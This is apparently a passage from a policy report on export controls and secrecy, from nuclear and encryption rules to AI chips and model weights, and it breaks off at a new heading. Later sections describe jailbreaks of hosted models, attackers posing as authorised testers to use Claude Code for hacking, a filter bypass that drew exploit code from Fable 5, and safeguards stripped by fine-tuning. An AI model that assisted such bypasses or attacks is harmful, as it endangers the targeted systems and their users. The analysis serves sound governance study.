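### Successors without a veto over sales

Some suppliers had already started coordinating separately on particular weapons. India's nuclear test in 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on what members should sell and under what conditions. In 1987 seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose strictest rules cover missiles able to carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres.

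The Wassenaar Arrangement took over CoCom's work on conventional weapons and dual-use goods in 1996. The membership information in the table comes from the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*.

| Group | Founded | Coverage | Russia a member? | China a member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material and equipment | Yes | Yes |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | No | No |
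| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | Yes | No |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Yes | No |

All four groups make decisions by consensus, but SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, notes that these decisions are binding only politically, not legally. Each government applies the control lists through its own laws and licenses its own exports. Under CoCom, a single member could block another country's sale. A Wassenaar member can't do that, but it can block additions to the group's control list.

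The veto became a serious problem when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The other members can't expel Russia without its consent, and it sees its veto as a way to block proposals that could harm its economic or security interests, according to an analysis quoted by the trade journal WorldECR (2024). But the existing lists were still useful. The United States, the European Union and others drew on them to decide which goods to stop selling to Russia, as SIPRI reports.

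For new technologies, like-minded governments have started to adopt matching national controls outside Wassenaar. On 6 September 2024 the United States introduced a rule that exempts exports of certain emerging technologies from licensing if the destination country has equivalent controls. Nine European countries, Japan and Australia had adopted or announced such controls by the time the Washington think tank CSIS published *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. Working outside Wassenaar lets governments act without Russian consent, but exporters have to compare several national lists, and a buyer may find a supplier in a country that hasn't joined.

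### The intrusion software entry

Requiring consensus also makes a badly worded control slow to fix. In December 2013 Wassenaar's members agreed to control tools for "intrusion software" after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

To meet the definition of intrusion software, code had to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to either extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Spyware fits this definition, but so do many of the exploits that researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. The entry controlled products for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

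Under the export controls, a researcher in Germany who privately sent an American company the details of an exploit might have needed a licence. If she had posted the same details on a public website, she would normally not have needed one, because the controls excluded published information. The controls therefore burdened coordinated disclosure, which companies and governments generally preferred, but not full disclosure.

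The Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015 and received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. HP withdrew that year as a sponsor of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because the rules were difficult to comply with. The United States then asked the other members to renegotiate the entry. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyber incidents from the controls on technical knowledge. They also narrowed the software entry to tools that command and control intrusion software.

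The correction took four years, even though few governments had wanted to restrict security research. The control also had a limited effect on its intended targets. The company that makes Pegasus, probably the best-known commercial spyware, is based in Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member.

### How satellite buyers avoided American parts

In 1996 President Clinton finished moving commercial satellites from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's controls. That February a Chinese Long March rocket carrying an American-built satellite had crashed just after launch. Engineers from the American manufacturers Loral and Hughes helped China investigate launch failures, and members of Congress feared that this advice would also improve Chinese missiles. Congress ordered all commercial satellites back onto the Munitions List from March 1999.

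The arms regulations also applied to some foreign satellites. Any foreign product containing an ITAR-controlled part becomes subject to the regulations, according to *ITAR Reform* by the law firm Milbank. A European manufacturer that used even one such American part therefore needed American permission to launch its satellite in China. The French company Alcatel, whose space business later became Thales Alenia Space, responded by developing an "ITAR-free" satellite without American parts. Alcatel's market share rose from around 10 per cent in 1998 to more than 20 per cent in 2004, according to The Space Review.

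The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) is the best record of how American companies reacted. Of the 3,780 organisations that answered its survey, 995 had used the export control system for space products. One company refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite manufacturer because it could not tell whether they needed a licence. Another said customers in allied countries treated it as "the supplier of last choice". Only 19 respondents had moved production or research abroad.

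Estimates of the damage vary widely. The industry's own figure comes from an article in Breaking Defense.

| Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2007 study | 1996–98 to 2002–05 | US share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% to 41% |
| The same study | 2003–06 | $588 million a year in lost foreign sales |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014 study | 2009–12 | $988 million to $2 billion in lost sales, or about $250–500 million a year |
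| The Space Review | From 1999 to the mid-2000s | $2.5–6 billion lost |
| Aerospace Industries Association | 1999–2009 | $21 billion in lost revenue, or about $2 billion a year |

The 2014 study asked companies to choose a range for their lost sales, then added up the low ends and the high ends separately to get a lower and an upper total. Two companies reported losing more than $100 million each, so together they account for at least a fifth of the lower total. Companies that want looser rules have a reason to give high figures. The trade association's estimate is several times larger than the government's and deserves the most suspicion.

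The telecom slump also makes it harder to tell how much the export rules affected the American market share. Satellite orders fell everywhere when the internet boom ended. That alone would not have lowered the American share, but American manufacturers had done unusually well in the late 1990s by building large fleets for new satellite-phone companies such as Iridium and Globalstar, which both went bankrupt. Without those orders, the American share would probably have dropped under any export rules. The euro was also weak in its first few years, which made European satellites cheaper.

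Alcatel's growth is better evidence of the rule's effect, because the company faced the same slump. The testimony about customers who avoided American parts also supports such an effect. The rule therefore probably caused a substantial part of the decline, but not all 22 percentage points.

There is little sign that the rule slowed China. American satellites stopped flying on Chinese rockets, and China's launch business lost many of its likely customers, but a Long March rocket launched an Alcatel satellite in 2005. China sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003 and destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007. The rule did stop American engineers from giving more of the advice that had alarmed Congress. A narrower rule on launches in China could have achieved that without discouraging a sale of magnets to Canada.

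On 10 November 2014 the U.S. government moved most commercial communications satellites, along with some remote-sensing satellites and radiation-hardened chips, back to the Commerce Department's list, according to *U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls Applicable to Satellites*. Sales to China remained banned.

### AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These chips depend on several chokepoints, which are materials, machines or services that few suppliers control. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Three companies make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The Netherlands and Japan have also adopted controls on chip-making equipment,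 but some American senators want to compel them to match American restrictions fully. Satellite buyers could avoid American rules by buying from Alcatel, but Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has no comparable alternative to ASML.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia illustrates the resulting gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment on its roofs. From this they estimated how much power the computers could use, and that about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B would fill the buildings. Since a 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of Nvidia's H100, the site has roughly the computing power of 81,000 H100s.

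This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate's 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Only two of the other Chinese sites the researchers examined seem likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The gap in total production is also large. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is a major constraint. Epoch AI, which published both analyses, estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

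The researchers attribute much of this lag to the export controls. Their explanation is more convincing than the same claim about Soviet computers, because they can identify the parts and machines Huawei lacks. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still have trailed Nvidia, but by less.

Production figures leave out the foreign chips that Chinese developers can use, including those they can rent in countries such as Malaysia without importing them. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Chinese access to foreign cloud services amounted to about 1 million H100s in 2026, roughly 12 times the capacity of Horinger. It expected this to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

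Others do import the chips illegally. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with his company's chips into China, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Prosecutors have brought cases of very different sizes:

- In Taiwan they charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers, as China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reported. With the usual eight chips in each, these would match about 2,600 H100s, or 3 per cent of Horinger.
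- In New York they charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over at least $2.5 billion of equipment. Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, describes the allegation that the group used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. The sum is about two-fifths of what Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that site cost.

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a common smuggling route. A front company buys the hardware legally, the paperwork names a customer who never receives it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends it on to China. A licensing office that relies on the exporter's documents can miss both this kind of lie about the buyer and lies about the product, like Toshiba Machine's.

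The Commerce Department's latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers both routes. Data centres abroad need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The forecast of 2.8 million rented H100s predates the rule, and it is too early to know how much that number will fall as a result.

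The controls have also encouraged Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The analysts attributed the projected fall to both the American restrictions and pressure from Beijing to buy from domestic suppliers.

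In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a fairly powerful older chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies had to wait months for permission to order it, and that the permission covered only certain institutions and uses. Beijing has since told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly in their operations abroad. China had planned to replace foreign chips long before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to choose Huawei even when its chips were worse, and lifting part of the ban did not win those customers back.

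## Which conditions separated restrictions that worked from those that failed?

Restrictions usually lasted longest when they covered something scarce that users could not copy, and they were most useful when they gave time to people who were ready to use it. Both patterns have exceptions, and no single condition explains which restrictions worked.

The table compares fifteen restrictions, and its entries are rough judgements. "Rediscovery" means how long outsiders took, or would probably have taken, to find the same thing without a leak.

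| Case | Holders | Physical chokepoint | Rediscovery | Foreign availability | Value of openness to defenders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission pact, 1939 | A few laboratories | None | Days or weeks | High | Some, as a warning | Failed |
| Fission review, 1940–45 | A few laboratories, one main journal | Pure graphite, heavy water | Months | Moderate | Low | Prevented publication; probably little delay to Germany |
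| Atomic bomb designs | One state, later several | Fissile material | A few years | Growing, through open literature | Low | Delayed, mostly by lack of material |
| Hydrogen bomb design | Five states by 1979 | Fissile material, test sites | 3 to 8 years (China, France) | Low | Low | Delayed, then published |
| Centrifuges | One consortium, a few states | Partial | Years | Grew through Khan's suppliers | Low | Delayed some buyers |
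| Cryptography research | Universities | None | Probably fast | Growing | High | Failed |
| Encryption exports | Many firms and hobbyists | None for software | Fast | High by 1999 | High | Delayed ordinary users; left weak codes behind |
| DVD keys | Hundreds of websites | Licensed players | Weeks | High | Low | Failed for the files; sales survived |
| Printed-gun files | Thousands of people | Weak | Fast | High | Low | Failed |
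| H5N1 papers | Two research groups | Virus samples, laboratories | Unknown | Moderate | Disputed | Failed after a few months' delay |
| Coordinated disclosure | Finder and software maker | None | 6–20% within a year | High | High | Useful delay |
| EternalBlue | One agency | None | Unknown | None known before the theft | High | Held for five years, then backfired |
| CoCom | Allied governments | Advanced machines | Years | Low while allies agreed | Low | Probably delayed |
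| Satellites | A few manufacturers | Weak | Already known abroad | High | Low | Backfired |
| AI chips | A few firms | Strong | Years | Limited to smuggling and rental | Low | Delayed so far |

### Chokepoints and foreign suppliers

A chokepoint helps because a machine or a kilogram of uranium can be in only one place, whereas someone who shares a file still has it. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that large movements of reactors, fuel and centrifuges are also relatively easy to notice.

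The centrifuge is the best counterexample. Khan's buyers ordered it in pieces that looked like ordinary industrial goods, and many of those pieces got past export controls. Kemp found that most of the countries he studied built centrifuges without help, which is even harder to reconcile with a strong chokepoint. He told MIT News that the tools needed to make them were state of the art in the 1950s, but that modern technology had since moved well beyond those tools. A product therefore stops being a chokepoint once ordinary workshops can make it. Nobody else can yet build ASML's best chip-making machines, but that may not last either.

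In 1982 a panel of American scientists and former officials tried to set conditions for restrictions in advance. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) recommended leaving university research alone unless the technology met all of these criteria:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
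- Its transfer would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit.
- The United States is the only source, or any friendly countries that could supply it have equally secure controls.

The panel wrote these criteria for research, but the last one would also have counted against the 1999 satellite rule, since buyers could turn to Alcatel, and against the 40-bit limit on encryption. Yet the encryption limit probably worked on ordinary users for years. Foreign availability defeats a control only if the people it targets seek out the foreign product.

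A control can also create foreign suppliers. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS navigation satellites until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that the possibility of losing access drove Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The argument is strongest for Europe, which, as an ally, had less reason to expect a cut-off. Russia and China would probably have wanted their own military navigation systems anyway.

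### Few holders, and the one who disagrees

A secret is easier to keep when few people hold it, but even a small group is riskier than it looks. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want to do good and can each act alone, for example by publishing a secret. Each person estimates the value of publishing with some random error. Even if publishing would be harmful, the secret gets out if one person overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial.

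Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that publication would do good. The chance that at least one of *N* people makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>, which is about 50 per cent for four people and 97 per cent for twenty.

Few groups held the information covered by the 1939 pact, but the pact still collapsed when one of them refused. That group also had its own interests, which the model doesn't include. Breit's review covered a similar number of laboratories and worked. Having few holders seems to help most when somebody can bind them all, as the journal's editor could in 1940. A restriction may fail even when there is only one holder, as the theft of EternalBlue showed.

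Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be much more reluctant to act alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, points out that they concede the historical record does not clearly support this. One of their examples is hard to judge. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that fission might make a bomb possible and at first told nobody. He confided in colleagues after war broke out because he feared that Germany was building one. He later decided that he had overestimated the threat, but could not have known that at the time.

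### How long a secret lasts, and what the time is worth

Outsiders can also end a secret by discovering it themselves. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that *n* groups are working on a problem and that each would rediscover the result at a rate of *r* per year, independently of the others. The rates add up, so the expected wait for the first rediscovery is 1/(*nr*) years. The chance that the secret lasts for *t* years is e<sup>−*nrt*</sup>. With *r* = 0.1, this gives:

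| Groups | Expected wait | Chance that the secret lasts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 90% |
| 5 | 2 years | 61% |
| 20 | 6 months | 14% |

The value of six months depends on how defenders use them. Suppose twenty groups are looking, the first to succeed attacks at once, and defenders need three months to protect themselves after learning of the danger. Suppose also that attackers can use a published result immediately.

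| Choice | When attacks can begin | Average time without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Immediately | 3 months |
| Keep it secret and warn nobody | After 6 months on average | 3 months |
| Keep it secret but warn defenders | After 6 months on average | 19 days |

If the holder warns defenders privately, defenders finish before any attack in 61 per cent of cases. Warning nobody only delays the same three months of danger, though the delay can still be valuable, for example if a war ends in the meantime. But the table overstates the value of warning nobody, because it is based on the assumption that defenders notice the first attack, and zero-day attacks can go on for months before anyone notices them.

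In practice, the rate of rediscovery varies over time. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* reports that, in the study by Herr, Schneier and Morris, other people rediscovered 13.9 per cent of Android flaws within 60 days, 19 per cent within 90 days and just over 21 per cent within 120 days. The risk was highest in the early weeks, perhaps because several people were already examining the same code.

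RAND's collection of zero-days shows a similar pattern over a longer period. According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, outsiders found 40 per cent of the flaws over 14 years. If RAND's first-year rate had stayed constant, they would have found 56 per cent. A secret that survives its first few months may therefore last longer than the simple constant-rate model predicts.

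The model also assumes that groups work independently, which they often don't. News of fission led physicists in Paris and New York to look for neutrons at the same time. In such cases, every group's rate jumps at once.

### When publication helps defenders

A warning is useful only if defenders can act on it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a framework for judging whether publishing research would help attackers or defenders more.

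Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another, or if they lack the skill or resources to apply it. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a result but not to find it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. An original insight helps skilled people who could not quite have reached it, while working code helps people with less skill.

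Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is sensible for a field that can coordinate, but less helpful to a scientist who, like Fermi in 1939, knows that a rival will soon publish regardless.

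For defenders, the framework's factors are whether they already knew of the danger, whether they can understand and apply the research, and how many more people would work on a solution. The other two factors are whether an effective solution exists and how much it would cost to spread.

Software flaws do well on these last points because fixes are usually quick to write and easy to distribute. Locks do worse because they are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear research does worst, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

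Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security practice. A student who had helped replicate the model pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

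Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws because it often exploits social habits. For example, criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Software might detect fake voices, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking every call could require surveillance. Publication may also help defenders little, because they are often large technology companies that might well have made the same discovery without it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

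Their argument still works well for impersonation and propaganda. It works less well for models that find software flaws, because companies can patch the flaws. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that defenders can make a cyberattack useless if they learn enough about it, which is not true of a nuclear missile. But defenders may be slower to adopt AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), operators of critical systems struggle to use AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality, while attackers face no such constraint. The report says it is uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

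The framework covers only security, so it can't settle whether to publish. A result that slightly helps attackers might also cure a disease.

### RAND's four analogues

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024), compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It finds that shared norms and cooperation between governments and private developers mattered in all four cases, and that physical things were much easier to govern than knowledge or software.

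Vermeer credits nuclear controls with some clear successes. Dozens of countries could have acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten did, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. The internet developed well under mostly private control, but its designers saw no large risks to human safety at the start. He treats encryption as a warning, partly because the conflict over export controls left lasting distrust of the NSA.

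Genetic engineering is another case, though it is not in the table. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming the work safely. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose DNA he had edited in breach of official rules. Vermeer thinks consensus was easier in the 1970s because a small community was discussing technical safety. Editing human embryos involved more people, more money and deeper ethical disagreements.

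His account of Asilomar is probably too favourable. Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus while their government was secretly developing biological weapons. The agreement restrained researchers who wanted to work safely, but it included no way to detect a state that didn't.

Vermeer's advice depends on how AI develops:

- If dangerous AI requires large resources and physical equipment that officials can monitor, governments could adapt nuclear controls, perhaps with an international agency.
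- If AI poses little risk, private organisations could govern it much as they do the internet.
- If dangerous AI is cheap to develop, governments should build norms with researchers, as in genetic engineering, and be wary of aggressive controls like those on encryption.

Vermeer's advice to rely on norms for cheap and dangerous AI is the hardest to accept. Norms work best in a small community whose members care about their reputations, and cheap technology reaches people outside it. Vermeer notes that many who signed a 2023 call for a pause in AI development ignored it. But he is right that controls on software would also struggle to contain such AI, so perhaps none of his four cases is a good model for it.

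### How much can these cases prove?

Most of the cases in the table are famous, so it probably overrepresents failures. For example, Davida's and Nicolai's secrecy orders are the best known, but according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the US government has issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography-related patents over the decades. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others protected something important and how many were pointless.

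Attempts to measure leaks have the same problem. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated the chance that any one person who shares a secret will expose it in a given year. He based his estimates on three secrets that had come out: the NSA's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which doctors withheld treatment from Black men, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million. If 1,000 people share a secret, his formula gives a 4 per cent chance of exposure within ten years at the lowest rate and 89 per cent at the highest.

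Grimes tried to keep his estimates of the leak rate low by assuming that very large numbers of people knew each secret. But his sample includes only secrets that were exposed, so even his lowest estimate could be too high for secrets in general.

The fifteen cases in the table are also connected. The US government was involved in nearly all of them, and the NSA in three. Wartime secrecy led to the Restricted Data rules, and people on both sides of later disputes learned from earlier ones. The table therefore provides much less evidence than fifteen unrelated cases would. With five conditions to choose from, someone could find a pattern in the table to support almost any policy.

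Even the results are open to dispute. Woodward and Rogoyski count the encryption controls as a failure, but the table lists delay as their effect.

Scholars also disagree about nuclear secrecy, according to Hatz (2025). Her paper, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Grace thought Szilard's campaign had limited or ambiguous success. The philosopher Toby Ord emphasised that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, while Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. Hatz thinks such comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ, because researchers can learn why an old policy would not work for AI.

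Better records would reduce the bias towards famous cases. The National Academies panel recommended in 1982 that the government regularly count the restrictions it placed on research through contracts. Such a count could show how many restrictions never became news without revealing the sensitive details.

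## How do AI model weights differ from what was restricted before?

Model weights can be copied as exactly as PGP's code or the Liberator's design files, but they are useless without advanced chips, much as a bomb design is useless without uranium. The older cases therefore suggest different conclusions about restricting weights. Which case fits best depends largely on whether the developer publishes the weights or offers only hosted access, in which customers send requests to the developer's servers and see only the answers.

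### Less skill, more hardware

Most of the technology in the earlier cases, such as Khan's centrifuges and the Liberator, needed a skilled user. A model supplies some of the skill its user lacks, because it can carry out a task and correct its own mistakes.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic believed that a group backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 companies and government bodies. It estimated that the tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at only four to six points per cycle. The attackers were probably professionals, so the case doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same. But models seem to reduce the difficulty that kept most people from using earlier files,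 which makes a successful restriction more valuable.

Governments can control the hardware that AI models need. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, but copying and running one takes much less. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file (8 trillion bits), which takes about 2.2 hours to copy at one gigabit a second. Developers can also store each weight in half a byte, with some loss of quality, or in two bytes. The last column shows how many Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, are needed just to hold the weights.

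| Storage per weight | File size | Copying at 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 gigabits a second | H100s to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a byte | 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes | 7 |
| 1 byte | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 13 |
| 2 bytes | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 25 |

The one-terabyte file is about 2.3 billion times the size of the shortest version of DeCSS. It is too long to print on a T-shirt, and a company's security staff have some chance of noticing a thief copying that much data. But it fits on a single external disk, so its size is no barrier to a firm or a state.

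Thirteen H100s are also a tiny fraction of the computing power of the data centre at Horinger, which is equivalent to about 81,000. Chip controls can limit what a rival trains and how many copies it runs, but they can't stop a government from running one copy of a stolen model. They are also a weak check on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed around half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size, although testing ideas at full scale takes far more chips and is easier to detect.

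### Access that a company can filter or withdraw

A company that hosts a model can see each request and refuse it, whereas a journal can't control what readers do with a paper after it is published. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of harmful hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the filter would still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

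Users can sometimes get around such filters with unusual prompts, which is called jailbreaking. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers pretended to work for a security company running an authorised test. The UK AI Security Institute found "vulnerabilities in every system" it tested for a December 2025 report, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic thinks that making a model fully resistant is probably impossible. But a company can strengthen the filter on its own servers, and the change applies to every user at once.

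Nobody can do this for published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a developer can't recall an open-weight model and that users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further). Windows users want Microsoft's fixes, but if a developer publishes a safer version of a model, an attacker has no reason to switch to it.

### Rivals and distillation

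France took eight years to get from its first fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb, but AI developers catch up with each other much faster. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026, completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By early July, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, had completed it in 1 of 10. Restricting one company's model therefore probably delays the spread of similar capabilities by only months.

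Hosted access can also help rivals catch up. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek use distillation to extract abilities from its models. The company that hosts the model can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but to prevent distillation completely it would have to stop selling access and keep the model to itself, as governments did with their cipher machines.

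### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put model weights under American export control for the first time. It took effect on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the Commerce Department's list under a new category, 4E091, and exempted published weights.

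According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule also exempted closed weights if the model was trained with fewer computing operations than the most advanced published model. If a Chinese company had published a model that took twice as many operations as the previous record, every closed American model trained with fewer operations than the new one would have become exempt. This built foreign availability into the rule, so officials would not have kept restricting models that anyone could match with a download. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because better training methods achieve more with the same computing.

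According to the National Law Review, the rule also applied to some weights that companies produced outside the United States using advanced chips or computers covered by American controls. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption for published weights left most open-source AI development uncontrolled. Controlling it would have required the government to depart from the published-information exclusion and argue in court over whether weights are speech.

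Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Just Security reports that on 13 May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". It also promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Nobody ever had to comply with the control on weights, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

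### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong filters and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

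Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The alarm had started with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's filters and made it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials gave several reasons for acting on the report:

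- Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
- An unnamed official said that Anthropic had not agreed to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)).
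- David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports his account.

These reasons support different orders. The need to strengthen government systems justifies a short delay for everyone, much as researchers keep a software flaw private for a time before publishing it. Fear of foreign spies justifies excluding certain foreigners. But an American criminal could have used the same bypass, and the order did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans. Americans lost access only because the company couldn't tell them apart from other users.

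Anthropic disputed the danger. It gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly took its side. If the tests are right, foreign spies could have got from Kimi K2.7 anything the order kept from them.

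However, the tests covered only what Amazon's method had unlocked. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. A broader jailbreak could have exposed those abilities. Anthropic said nobody had found one yet, but it expected somebody eventually would.

### Eighteen days

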